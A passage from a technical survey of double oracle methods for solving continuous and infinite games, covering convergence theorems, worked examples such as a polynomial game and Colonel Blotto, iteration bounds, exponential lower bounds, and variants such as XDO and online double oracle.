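| 6 | 3/16 (13/15), 9/32 (2/15) | 1 (0.794), −1 (0.206) | 15/64, ±1 | −0.482 | −0.478 | 0.004 |

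In round 1, player 1's payoff against 0 is −2x², so 0 is already the best response and earns 0. Against player 1's strategy 0, player 2 picks y = 1, because player 1's payoff is −y and this lowers it to −1. In round 2, player 2 switches to 1. Player 1's payoff is then 3x − 2x² − 1, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at x = 3/4.

Round 3 is the first with a mixed equilibrium. The restricted game has these payoffs:

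| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 3/4 | −9/8 | 1/8 |

If player 1 chooses 3/4 with probability s, player 2 is indifferent when −9s/8 = −(1 − s) + s/8, which gives s = 4/9. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 chooses 0 and 1 equally often. Against this mixture, k = 3/2 and player 1's best response, 3/8, earns −7/32. Player 1's mixture has mean 1/3 and mean square 1/4, so U(p, y) = 2y/3 − 2y²/3 − 1/2, which equals −11/6 at y = −1. The gap is −7/32 + 11/6 = 155/96, or about 1.615.

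From round 4 on, player 2 has both −1 and 1 and uses nothing else. Player 1 earns 3m − 1 − 2s on average against 1 and −7m + 1 − 2s against −1. These are equal when m = 1/5, so player 1 mixes two numbers whose average is 1/5. They are the nearest members of the population on either side, a and b. For player 1 to be indifferent between them, the parabola −2x² + kx must have the same height at a and b, which gives k = 2(a + b). Its peak, and so the best response, is the midpoint (a + b)/2. A parabola with leading coefficient −2 rises from either point to its midpoint by

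$$2\left(\frac{b-a}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(b-a)^2}{2}$$

Player 2 already has −1 and 1, which are both exact best responses to a mixture with mean 1/5. Player 2 therefore gains nothing, and the expression above is the whole gap.

The algorithm has turned into bisection. Each round replaces a or b by the midpoint, which halves the distance between them and divides the gap by four. In round 4 the distance is 3/8 and the gap is 9/128, so for t ≥ 4 the gap in round t is

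$$\frac{9}{128}\cdot\frac{1}{4^{\,t-4}}$$

With ε = 0.001, the algorithm stops in round 8 with a gap of about 0.0003. With ε = 0 it never stops, because repeated halving never reaches 1/5. Player 1's mixtures converge weakly to choosing 1/5 with certainty, yet none of them gives 1/5 any probability.

### Why the gap can rise

The gap rises twice in this run before it falls sharply. Solving a restricted game protects a player only against replies already in the opponent's population. In round 3, player 1 mixes 0 and 3/4 because that is the best defence against 0 and 1. This mixture is very weak against −1, which player 2 has not yet found, so player 1's guarantee falls from −1 to −1.833. Once −1 is in the population, player 1 defends against it, and the guarantee rises to −0.55.

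The payoff at the restricted equilibrium is a poor measure of progress. In the first five rounds it is 0, −1, −0.5, −0.55 and −0.484. In round 3 it is within 0.02 of the true value, even though the gap is largest in that round.

A user can stop the gap in the final answer from rising by keeping the best strategy found so far for each player. The two strategies can come from different rounds because the guarantee depends only on player 1's strategy and the concession only on player 2's. For example, player 1's mixture from round 5 guarantees −0.4844, and player 2's mixture from round 4 concedes at most −0.4797. Their gap is about 0.005, compared with 0.018 for the pair from round 5. The algorithm itself still responds to the latest restricted equilibrium, as the theorem requires.

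### Why only subsequences converge

The gap tends to zero along the whole sequence. If it did not, infinitely many rounds would have gaps above some positive number. Those rounds would contain a convergent subsequence, and by step 4 its gaps would tend to zero, a contradiction. The strategies may still fail to converge, because a best response need not be unique.

Adam and colleagues show this by duplicating a strategy set. They start with any continuous game on the interval from 0 to 1 in which double oracle runs forever, then give player 1 a second interval, from 2 to 3, on which x earns what x − 2 earned before. Each of player 1's best responses now has an equally good copy in the other interval. An oracle that returns the original in odd rounds and the copy in even rounds is exact, but its responses alternate between the two intervals forever.

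The same construction works for the polynomial game, with the twin of x at x + 3. Bisection proceeds as before, except that some of the points are now twins. In rounds 5 to 8, player 1 puts total probability 14/15, 13/15, 1 and 7/15 on twins. This cycle then repeats, so the mixed strategies do not converge, but the subsequences formed by taking every fourth round do. One of their limits puts probability 14/15 on the twin of 1/5 and 1/15 on 1/5 itself. It is an equilibrium strategy because a point and its twin are interchangeable.

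This is rarely a practical problem. If the game has only one equilibrium, every convergent subsequence has the same limit, so by compactness the whole sequence converges to it. Even with several equilibria, a user who sets a positive tolerance needs only one pair whose gap is within it.

### Experiments and the effect of the starting strategies

Adam and colleagues compared double oracle with fictitious play, in which each player responds in every round to the average of the opponent's past choices. On the polynomial game, from a random starting pair, the upper and lower bounds on the value closed in much faster under double oracle. The authors found the same on a second game, based on a standard test function for optimisation software by Alex Townsend:

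$$u(x,y)=-\cos^2\big((x-0.1)y\big)-x\sin(3x+y)$$

Here x runs from −2.25 to 2.5 and y from −2.5 to 1.75. Double oracle ended with player 1 mixing over four points. Fictitious play seemed to approach a continuous distribution with peaks at those four points.

The oracle searched a grid in both games, so the runs solved a finite game apart from the random starting points, and part 1 of the theorem applies to them. The plots show the number of iterations rather than computing time. Each iteration of double oracle requires solving a linear program that fictitious play does not need, although the program is small in these games.

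The oracle was exact for the continuous version of Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides one unit of force among the battlefields and a lead of c wins a battlefield outright. Its mixed-integer program has two binary variables for each pair of battlefield and strategy in the opponent's mixture, indicating whether the difference in forces has passed −c and whether it has passed c. The program therefore grows with the number of strategies in the mixture, and has 400 such variables when the opponent mixes 20 strategies on ten battlefields.

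The authors ran Blotto with three equally valuable battlefields, and with ten battlefields worth 3, 4 and so on up to 12. The size of c appeared to affect convergence more than the number of battlefields did. They list Blotto among the games on which double oracle beat fictitious play, but they present Blotto results only for double oracle.

With three battlefields, convergence was much faster when both players started with the three strategies that send the whole army to one battlefield than when they started at a random point. The starting point matters because a best response to (y₁, y₂, y₃) can be (y₁ + c, y₂ + c, y₃ − 2c), which wins two battlefields by exactly the margin needed and gives up the third. If c is 1/32 and the starting strategies are multiples of 1/32, these responses are also multiples of 1/32, so the run stays on a grid that contains an equilibrium. From a random start,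 the responses lie on a shifted grid that may not contain one.

When both players then started with the entire grid, the first restricted equilibrium was already an equilibrium of the full game. With three battlefields this takes little computation, because the grid has 153 points for c = 1/16 and 561 for c = 1/32. With ten battlefields and c = 1/16, it would have about two million.

The algorithm may not stop immediately even if it starts with the equilibrium supports. In the polynomial game, these are 1/5 for player 1 and −1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 then has only one strategy, which earns −0.48 against either of player 2's, so every mixture of −1 and 1 is optimal for player 2 in the restricted game. Only the mixture with probability 0.78 on 1 has a gap of zero. A linear-programming solver may return a different mixture, and the algorithm then continues.

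### Many players and general payoffs

*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extended the theorem to any number of players and to payoffs that need not sum to zero. Each player has a compact strategy set and a continuous payoff function. In every round, the multiple oracle algorithm finds an equilibrium of the restricted game, computes each player's best response to the other players' mixed strategies, and adds these responses to the restricted game. It stops when no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

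The guarantee has the same form. With a positive ε, the algorithm stops at an ε-equilibrium after finitely many rounds. With ε = 0, it either stops at an equilibrium or runs forever, in which case every limit of a subsequence is an equilibrium. The four steps of the proof still apply to each player separately, because none of them requires the payoffs to sum to zero. Votroubek observes that the argument also gives another proof of Glicksberg's theorem, since it assumes only that finite games have equilibria and obtains an equilibrium of the continuous game as a limit.

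The restricted games become much harder to solve, because linear programming is no longer enough and no efficient method is known for finite games in general. In Votroubek's tests on random two-player games with 20 strategies each, a linear program took 0.02 milliseconds on average when the payoffs summed to zero. Without that condition, the faster of two general methods took 0.18 seconds. The slower one solved only 59 per cent of games with 40 strategies within 20 seconds. A linear program can still solve the restricted game for some multi-player games, such as those in which every player plays separate two-player games against their neighbours in a network and all the payoffs together sum to zero.

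The result is also less useful when the payoffs do not sum to zero, because such a game can have equilibria with different payoffs, and these may not be interchangeable. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both start at 0, then 0 is the best response to 0, and the algorithm stops at once with the worse of the two pure equilibria. A user also cannot safely combine strategies from different rounds, because they may belong to different equilibria. In this game, if one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, both earn nothing.

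Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the stopping rule is looser than double oracle's because it allows each player a gain of up to ε, so the gap can be as large as 2ε.

Kroupa and Votroubek measure convergence with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one mixed strategy into another. On a compact set, convergence in this distance is equivalent to weak convergence. The more familiar total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two strategies assign to the same set, is too strict. In the polynomial game, the total variation distance between player 1's mixture and the equilibrium strategy stays at 1 because the mixture never includes 1/5. The Wasserstein distance falls from about 0.19 in round 4 to about 0.02 in round 5.

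Kroupa and Votroubek also track the Wasserstein distance between the strategies of successive rounds as a sign of convergence. The strategies converged in all of their sample games. However, a small distance is not a reliable stopping rule, because Player 1's strategy in the polynomial game is 0 in both of the first two rounds, so its distance is zero while the gap is above 1.

The experiments support the method mainly for games with few dimensions and small supports. On 100 random five-player network games with polynomial payoffs, the method reached ε = 0.01 in 0.78 seconds on average. For polynomials, the oracle can use global optimisation methods that certify the best response. Some other examples used a local solver, which gives no such certificate, so the theorem does not apply to those runs, even where the answers were good.

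The algorithm can take many rounds even when best responses are exact and each player's strategy is a single number. Votroubek built a two-player, non-zero-sum game on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 0. Starting at 1, the algorithm took 14,424 rounds to reach ε = 0.001.

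## How many iterations it can take

The theorem for compact strategy sets guarantees that double oracle will reach any positive tolerance, but it does not bound the number of rounds. Adam and colleagues list the speed of convergence as an open problem. If the payoff cannot change too fast, a short argument gives a bound, which is useful in one or two dimensions but not for a neural network. Some games do need exponentially many rounds.

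### A bound from packing

Suppose the payoff is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving either player's strategy by a distance δ changes the payoff by at most Lδ, whatever the opponent does. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

Take a round in which the restricted equilibrium (p, q) has a gap above ε. The gap adds up two gains, so at least one player gains more than ε/2 by switching. Say it is player 1, whose best response is x\*. Every strategy x′ already in player 1's population earns at most U(p, q) against q, because p is a best response within that population. Hence

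$$U(x^*,q)-U(x',q)>\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Two strategies whose payoffs differ by more than ε/2 must be more than ε/(2L) apart. The new strategy is therefore more than ε/(2L) away from every strategy player 1 already had.

So each round with a gap above ε gives at least one player a strategy that is far from all their earlier ones. A compact set has room for only finitely many points that are all this far apart. Let N(X, δ) be the largest number of points in X that are all more than δ from each other, which is known as a packing number. The gap falls to ε or below after at most

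$$N\!\left(X,\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\right)+N\!\left(Y,\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\right)-2$$

expansions. The 2 comes off because each player's starting strategy already takes up one place.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the points must be more than 0.05 apart. The interval from 0 to 1 has room for 20 of them, and the unit cube in d dimensions for 20ᵈ. The bound is then 38 expansions for d = 1 and 798 for d = 2, which a computer can do if the oracle is fast. For d = 10 it is about 2 × 10¹³. For a network with a million weights between 0 and 1, the bound has more than 1.3 million digits.

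Even in one dimension, the bound can be far higher than the number of iterations needed. The polynomial game from the previous sections has slopes of up to 11 in x and 10 in y. For ε = 0.001 this gives a bound of 83,998 expansions, but the run that started at 0 took seven. The gap is large because the packing argument allows for new strategies scattered over the whole interval, while the responses in this run closed in on 1/5.

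### A continuous game that takes the long way

Let both players choose a number from 0 to 1, and let player 1 receive

$$u(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x-y}{c},-1,1\right)$$

where clip replaces anything below −1 by −1 and anything above 1 by 1. The higher number wins, and a lead of c or more wins outright. The payoff is continuous, and at the only equilibrium both players choose 1.

Suppose both players start at 0. Every number from c upwards earns the maximum payoff against 0, so each is an exact best response. If both oracles return c, both players play c in the new restricted game, and the best responses then begin at 2c. Each round moves the players up by c, but each could still gain 1 by switching, so the gap stays at 2. With c = 0.01, the players reach 1 after 100 expansions, and the gap drops from 2 to 0 in a single round.

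The Lipschitz constant is 1/c = 100, so the packing bound for a tolerance of 1.9 is 210 expansions. The run takes 100 expansions, each of which adds a strategy for both players. So for a coarse tolerance like this one, no argument that uses only the Lipschitz constant could improve the bound by much more than a factor of two.

This unlucky choice among ties can easily happen in practice, because a grid search that scans upwards and keeps the first maximum will always return the smallest winning number. An oracle that chose randomly among the tied responses would, on average, at least halve the remaining distance to 1 in each round. Putting both endpoints in the starting populations solves the game at once. The continuous Colonel Blotto game uses the same clipped difference on every battlefield, which may be why its convergence depended more on c than on the number of battlefields.

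The method can still take many iterations when there are no ties between best responses. Suppose the payoff is changed so that a lead of exactly c earns 2, falling steadily to 1 as the lead grows to 2c. The payoff is still continuous, but the unique best response to any number up to 1 − c is now the number c higher. Starting from 0, every exact oracle therefore has to take all the steps.

### The bigger-number game

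In one dimension, a run can be slow only if the payoff is steep. Zhang and Sandholm found games that have short descriptions but take exponentially many rounds. Their main example is a finite version of the game just described. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, or 2 if the number is higher by exactly 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

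If the highest number in an opponent's mixture is m, then m + 1 beats everything in the mixture and scores the extra point against m. Any higher number also wins, but never scores the extra point. The highest number in either population can therefore rise by at most 1 per round. As long as neither player has n − 1, each can beat the other's whole mixture, so the gap is at least 2.

If the starting numbers are random, the higher of the two is about 2n/3 on average, which leaves at least n/3 rounds. The restricted equilibria and best responses are unique in every round, so a better tie-breaking rule cannot reduce the number of rounds.

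This is a serious lower bound because a very small game can have an enormous n. Zhang and Sandholm let the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. Computing the final score only requires tracking whether the numbers so far are equal, whether one is ahead by exactly 1, or whether one is further ahead. A lead of more than 1 can never shrink, so it settles the score. A lead of 1 stays at 1 only if the leader writes 0 and the other player writes 1, as with 1000 and 0111, which are 8 and 7.

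A game with k digits has about three undecided states per digit, but each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies, and the expected number of double oracle rounds is of order 2ᵏ. For k = 20, there are about 60 states and 1,048,576 strategies, and double oracle takes roughly 350,000 rounds or more on average.

The same game shows that the number of iterations can grow exponentially with dimension, as the packing bound allows. Suppose each player chooses, for every digit, a probability of writing 1. A strategy is then a point in a k-dimensional cube whose corners are the original whole numbers. The payoff is continuous, and its slope in each coordinate is at most 4. If both players start at corners, every best response is again a unique corner, so the run is the same as before and takes up to 2ᵏ − 1 expansions. The argument does not cover starting points inside the cube, because those mix all the numbers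 from the beginning.

### What each lower bound assumes

Zhang and Sandholm prove five such results, which differ in the structure of the game and in their assumptions about the starting strategies and ties. In the table, "worst" means an adversary makes the choice so as to prolong the run, and "any" means the result holds for every choice. In a tree game, only one sequence of moves leads to each state. In all five games, the number of rounds is exponential in k for every tolerance below the one in the last column.

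| Game | Structure | Smallest equilibrium support | Starting strategies | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Tolerance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | zero-sum, visible state | exponential in k | any | any | any | exponentially small in k |
| Bigger number | zero-sum, hidden state | 1 | random | unique | unique | a constant |
| Bigger number without the extra point | zero-sum, visible state | 1 | random | unique | worst | 2 |
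| Incrementing game | not zero-sum, tree | 1 | worst | worst | any | 1/k |
| Matching pennies with distractions | zero-sum, visible state, tree | 2 | worst | worst | worst | 2/k |

In the guessing game, player 1 writes a string of k digits and player 2 wins only by writing the same one. Player 1 has to mix over all the strings, so an exact equilibrium needs exponentially large populations. Double oracle finds an approximate equilibrium quickly, because after 2t rounds both players have the same t strings and their mixed strategies form a 1/t-equilibrium. In the other four games, double oracle takes exponentially long even to get near an equilibrium, although the equilibria are small.

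The third game in the table is the clipped-difference game restricted to multiples of c. It needs an adversary to choose the best responses, for the same reason.

In the last game, chance picks one of k situations. In one, the players play matching pennies. In each of the others, player 2 wins only by playing 1 when player 1 plays 0, so player 1 should always play 1 there. But a best response to a particular opponent has to play 1 only in the situations where that opponent does. Player 2 can work through the combinations of moves in those situations like a counter, and each new combination defeats all the responses player 1 has collected. Player 2 gains nothing by this and does it only because an adversary breaks the ties.

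This suggests adding a response only if it improves the player's payoff by a minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm show that their proof for the last game fails with any positive minimum, but the other four results still hold. They leave open whether this rule, or another simple change, guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in zero-sum tree games. They also don't know whether double oracle can be exponentially slow in a tree game without an adversary.

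These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm themselves note that tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough in practice.

### Small supports and low rank

An equilibrium that uses only a few strategies might seem easy to find. Separable games, such as those with polynomial payoffs, always have one, and Stein and colleagues sharpen the bound on its size by using the rank of the game. For player 1 in a zero-sum game, the rank is the smallest number r for which the payoff has the form

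$$u(x,y)=h_0(y)+\sum_{i=1}^{r}g_i(x)\,h_i(y)$$

and some equilibrium has player 1 mixing at most r + 1 pure strategies. In one of their examples, a non-zero-sum game with cubic payoffs, this reduces the bound from five strategies for each player to two for one and four for the other. For the polynomial game above, it reduces the bound from four to three. Restricting the players to some of their strategies never raises the rank, so every restricted game also has an equilibrium within the same bound.

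The theorem guarantees that a small equilibrium exists, but it does not limit the number of rounds, because double oracle can find the equilibrium's strategies only as best responses to the mixtures it computes along the way. In the bigger-number game, if both players start at 0, every restricted equilibrium, including the final one, uses one strategy per player. The populations still have to contain every number between 0 and the final strategy. The polynomial game also has a small equilibrium that the algorithm never reaches exactly.

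Low rank itself does help. The packing argument needs new strategies to differ in payoff, and it uses distance only to limit how many can do so. When the rank is r, the payoff functions u(x, ·) all lie in an r-dimensional space, even if x has thousands of coordinates. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, comparing volumes in that space shows that at most

$$\left(1+\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r}$$

of them can differ pairwise by more than ε/2 somewhere. Adding the two players' numbers bounds the rounds. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, this gives 1,681 for each player, whatever the dimension of the strategies.

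The bigger-number game is slow despite its tiny support because its rank is very large, exactly 2ᵏ − 1 without the extra point. Even for separable games, the bound grows exponentially with the rank, so it is practical only for very low ranks. The threshold dimension leads to bounds for payoffs that are not separable.

### Would another algorithm do better?

PSRO can train new policies against targets other than an equilibrium of the restricted game, so a better choice of target might avoid the slow runs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Global PSRO, prove that no rule that chooses the target using only the restricted game's payoffs avoids them in every game. For any such rule and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which the method, even with an exact oracle, either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.

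The proof constructs a game to fit the rule, one strategy at a time. Each step applies the rule to the current payoff table to get a mixture, then adds a strategy that is a best response to this mixture, was not a best response to any earlier one, and beats every existing strategy. The last strategy added beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, and the method cannot find it before it has added all the others. If at some point no new strategy is a best response to the rule's mixture, the method stalls without finding an equilibrium.

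For some of these games, a different rule would finish in at most S + 2 iterations, where S is the size of the equilibrium support, but it requires payoffs from the full game. Global PSRO approximates that information by training several candidate responses and keeping the one that makes the enlarged population least exploitable. Zhang and colleagues prove better bounds for Global PSRO on their own hard games, but not for games in general.

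A different lower bound covers every algorithm that relies on best-response oracles. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, by Hazan and Koren (2015), gives a learning algorithm of this kind that runs in about √N time for N strategies, and shows that none can be faster by more than logarithmic factors. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) states the consequence for N × N games with payoffs of 1 and −1. No randomised algorithm can reliably estimate the game's value to within 1/4 in time below a constant times √N/log³N, even with exact oracles for both players and free access to individual payoffs.

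When N is exponential in the length of the game's description, √N is exponential too, so a faster method has to use the game's structure.

### Extensive-form double oracle

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that many games are played move by move. An infostate is everything a player has observed and done up to one of their decisions. A pure strategy fixes an action at every infostate, so with A actions at each of I infostates there are Aᴵ pure strategies. Ordinary double oracle mixes whole pure strategies, so a player draws one and must follow it to the end of the game.

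Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets players switch between strategies during the game. At each infostate, the restricted game allows any action that at least one strategy in the population would take there. The algorithm solves this larger restricted game, computes best responses in the full game, and adds their actions to the restricted game.

Here, a best response that improves on the restricted equilibrium must use an action that the restricted game did not yet allow. Each new action adds at least one new infostate, so the number of rounds is at most the total number of infostates, including those where the game ends. The corresponding bound for ordinary double oracle is the number of pure strategies.

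In one example from McAleer and colleagues, player 1 chooses which of two rock-paper-scissors games to play, and both players see the choice. Player 2 has nine plans, because each plan names a move for both games. PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 runs with exact best responses. In a larger example, chance picks one of m matching-pennies games with n actions each. XDO finishes in 2n rounds however large m is, while the best known upper bound for ordinary double oracle is 2nᵐ rounds. For n = 3 and m = 10, XDO takes 6 rounds and the bound for double oracle is 118,098. For a slightly altered version of these games, McAleer and colleagues prove that PSRO needs at least m(n − 1) + 1 rounds, which is 21 for the same n and m.

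Recombining plans also speeds up the bigger-number game. Suppose both players start at 0 and each response fixes one digit for every position. The first response is 1, so the players can now choose either value for the last digit. The next is 2, or 10 in binary, which gives them the same choice for the digit before it, so they can also pick 3. The next is 4, and after k expansions every number is available, whereas ordinary double oracle needs 2ᵏ − 1. XDO's general guarantee does not imply this result, because each infostate includes the player's own earlier digits, so the number of infostates grows exponentially with k.

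A method that takes fewer rounds can still need more computation. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses a version of XDO that solves each restricted game by an iterative method and halves the permitted error each time. The computation needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so each halving quadruples it, and ten halvings multiply it by about a million. In the worst case, the total is exponential in the number of infostates. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives two variants whose total computation is polynomial.

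XDO's bound does not carry over to continuous actions, because each action can lead to a different infostate, which makes the number of infostates infinite. If each player makes only one choice, as in the polynomial game or Colonel Blotto, XDO has nothing to recombine and is the same as double oracle. McAleer and colleagues built a neural version that handles continuous actions, but they say it has no known convergence guarantee in games with such actions.

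### Rates that depend on the final population

The newest rate result, from Wang and colleagues' work on Virtual Double Oracle, concerns methods that never solve the restricted game exactly. Instead, each player keeps a weight for every strategy found so far and adjusts it after each learning step according to how well that strategy did. Online double oracle, an earlier method of this kind, resets all the weights to equal values whenever it adds a strategy. After T learning steps, its gap is at most of order √(K ln K / T), where K is the size of the larger final population.

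Virtual Double Oracle keeps the old weights. It gives the newcomer the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, which depends only on its payoff against the opponent's average strategy so far. If a newcomer immediately takes half of the play, the bound charges ln 2 for it, and it charges more if the share is larger. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the total charge for each player is at most cK, a suitable learning rate gives

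$$\text{gap within the populations}\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2cK}{T}}$$

For example, if each player starts with one strategy and ends with 100, and no newly added strategy is played more than half the time, about 55,000 learning steps guarantee a gap of 0.1. Most of these steps take little compute because they only update weights and do not call the oracle. Wang and colleagues support the condition on the total charge with measurements but do not prove that it always holds.

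The inequality covers only deviations to strategies already in the final populations. The full exploitability gap also includes whatever the players could gain from strategies not yet found, which an exact best-response calculation can measure. The result also doesn't establish how large K will become. In the bigger-number game, the method still adds one number at a time, so starting from 0 it needs a K of 2ᵏ to reach the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues state that they have no finite-time rate that is independent of the population.

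## Bounds that do not depend on the number of strategies

The packing bound grows exponentially with the number of coordinates because it counts how many strategies fit into the strategy set, even if many of them earn nearly the same payoffs. Other bounds depend on how complicated the payoff is, or count only the strategies that a run finds. Some of these bounds stay finite for infinite strategy sets, including sets that are not compact.

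### The pattern behind the slow runs

The threshold dimension of a win-lose game is the largest m for which there are strategies x₁, …, x_m for player 1 and y₁, …, y_m for player 2 such that x_i wins against y_j exactly when i ≥ j. For m = 4, player 1's results look like this, with 1 for a win:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
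| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If player 1 wins draws, this is the bigger-number game with four numbers. The game that slows double oracle down therefore has the same pattern that the threshold dimension measures.

For real-valued payoffs, the fat-threshold dimension at scale ε is the size of the largest pattern in which the payoff is at least θ + ε where the table has a 1 and at most θ where it has a 0. The same θ must apply to the whole pattern. In the bigger-number game, player 1 earns at least 0 with an equal or higher number and at most −1 with a lower one, so n numbers form a pattern of size n at scale 1.

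The dimension is finite at every scale in a continuous game. If i < k, then x_i and x_k earn payoffs at least ε apart against y_k, so they must be at least some fixed distance apart, and a compact set can contain only finitely many such strategies. A game without compact strategy sets can also have a small dimension. In "Guess My Number", where Bob tries to match Alice's number (see the section on existence), no pattern is larger than 2.

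### An algorithm in which the players take turns

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variant of double oracle finds an approximate equilibrium whenever the fat-threshold dimension is finite. (An ERM oracle finds the best fit to past data. In a game, it is a best-response oracle.) The algorithm works as follows, with player 1 as the maximiser.

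1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Let player 1 use any strategy in X while player 2 uses only the current population. Find an approximate equilibrium of this half-restricted game, and add all the strategies that player 1 mixes in it to player 1's population.
3. Do the same for player 2, against player 1's enlarged population.
4. Compute the value of the restricted game before and after each turn. If either turn changed it by at most ε, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

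The algorithm returns the mixture each player used while restricted, because that mixture had to perform well against an opponent who could play any strategy.

To solve a half-restricted game, the restricted player uses multiplicative weights, a learning rule that raises the weights of strategies that did well and lowers the others. The unrestricted player responds by calling the oracle, whose answer may fall short of the best payoff by up to ε. If the restricted player has n strategies, the two players' average play is an approximate equilibrium after on the order of ln n/ε² steps. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, ln n/ε² is about 230, and each step can produce a new strategy.

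The algorithm of Assos and colleagues differs from ordinary double oracle both in turn-taking and in adding strategies in large batches, though they present turn-taking as the difference. Ordinary double oracle adds one response to a restricted equilibrium, so their theorem does not bound how many rounds ordinary double oracle takes.

Taking turns does not prevent the slow run in the bigger-number game either, because each turn raises the highest number by at most 1. The value switches between a win for one player and a win for the other after every turn, and for small ε the algorithm cannot stop until it reaches the largest allowed number.

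### Why a long run forces a large pattern

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm runs for T rounds without stopping. In each round, player 1's turn raises the restricted value by more than ε, and player 2's turn then lowers it by more than ε.

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2/ε bands of width ε/2. Some band must contain the value after player 1's turn in at least εT/2 of the T rounds. In each of these rounds, player 2's turn then lowers the value to more than ε/2 below the bottom of that band.

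We pair player 1's best mixture from one of these rounds, i, with player 2's best mixture from round k, which may be the same round. Populations only grow, so if i is later than k, player 1's mixture was chosen to do well against every strategy in player 2's, and the payoff is at or above the band. Otherwise, player 2's mixture was chosen to do well against every strategy in player 1's, and the payoff is below the band by more than ε/2. The order of the rounds therefore determines where the payoff falls relative to the band, so these mixtures form a "who is higher" pattern of size at least εT/2. If such patterns cannot exceed some size M, the algorithm stops after about 2M/ε rounds.

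This pattern consists of mixed strategies, while the fat-threshold dimension counts pure ones. To get a pattern of pure strategies, Assos and colleagues replace each mixture with an equal mixture of a fixed number of strategies sampled from it, which barely changes the payoffs. For any two rounds, some pair of positions in the samples must then have a payoff difference in the right direction. They label the two rounds with those positions and the payoff level. By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough collection of rounds contains a sizeable group in which every pair of rounds has the same label, and the strategies at those positions form the pure pattern. But the collection may have to be enormous to guarantee even a modest group.

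### Putting numbers into the bound

Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the number of oracle calls, up to a constant factor, by

$$\min\left\{e^{\,C d/\varepsilon^{2}},\ \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C I^{2} m/\varepsilon^{5}}\right\}$$

Here m is the fat-threshold dimension and d is the sequential fat-shattering dimension, both at scale ε/C. The sequential fat-shattering dimension is the real-valued version of the Littlestone dimension. The quantity I measures the extent to which one player can, by choosing a strategy, produce any combination of high and low payoffs across a set of the other player's strategies. The constant C is the same for all games, but the theorem does not give its value.

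If ε = 0.1 and, generously, C, d, I and m all equal 1, the first expression is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, and the second is 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The proof guarantees only a 5ε-equilibrium, so a player might still gain 0.5 by changing strategy in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Limiting that gain to 0.1 requires ε = 0.02, which makes the smaller expression a number with 1,086 digits. By comparison, the packing bound for ordinary double oracle was 38 expansions with one number per player, slope 1 and a gap of 0.1.

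The theorem is therefore useful for showing that a method can succeed, especially when the strategy sets are not compact or the payoff is discontinuous, but it does not help in planning a run.

In games of low rank, the same proof gives much smaller bounds. The payoff functions of mixtures lie in the same r-dimensional space as those of pure strategies, so the volume argument from the previous section limits the size of patterns of mixtures without Ramsey's theorem. For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, no such pattern has more than 1,681 members, and the algorithm stops within about 34,000 rounds.

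For methods that rely on best-response oracles, any bound that depends only on the Littlestone dimension d must grow at least about as fast as 2^(d/2). This follows from Hazan and Koren's lower bound of about √N for such methods in games with N strategies per player, because d is at most log₂ N in these games, as Assos and colleagues point out. The lower bound is for a fixed accuracy of 1/4, so it does not explain the powers of 1/ε in the exponents above.

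Other algorithms take a number of steps that is only polynomial in d, but they need a different oracle. At each step, this oracle has to compute the Littlestone dimension of a changing set of strategies, which is hard even to approximate in finite games.

Assos and colleagues also extend their method to games with many players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. In these games it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over all players' strategies from which no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy in advance. They convert the problem into a two-player zero-sum game. One player proposes a strategy for each player in the original game, and the other names one of those players and a deviation, and earns what that player would gain by deviating. The exponent becomes a constant times the number of players in the original game times d/ε³.

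### Online double oracle

A second group of bounds depends on K, the size of the larger final population. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first such bound for a method that never solves the restricted game. Each player runs multiplicative weights on their own population and, after every step, asks the oracle for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last restart. If the response is new, the player adds it and restarts with equal weights.

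The proof uses regret, which is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. The gap of the players' average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T, the number of steps. Each population size has its own time window, and in a window of length T_i with i strategies the regret is at most √(T_i ln i / 2) if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A window lasts only while the best response to its average play is already in the population. The bound therefore covers deviations to every strategy in the game, apart from a small correction for the step that ends the window. Adding up the windows gives

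$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{K_1\ln K_1}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K_2\ln K_2}{2T}}$$

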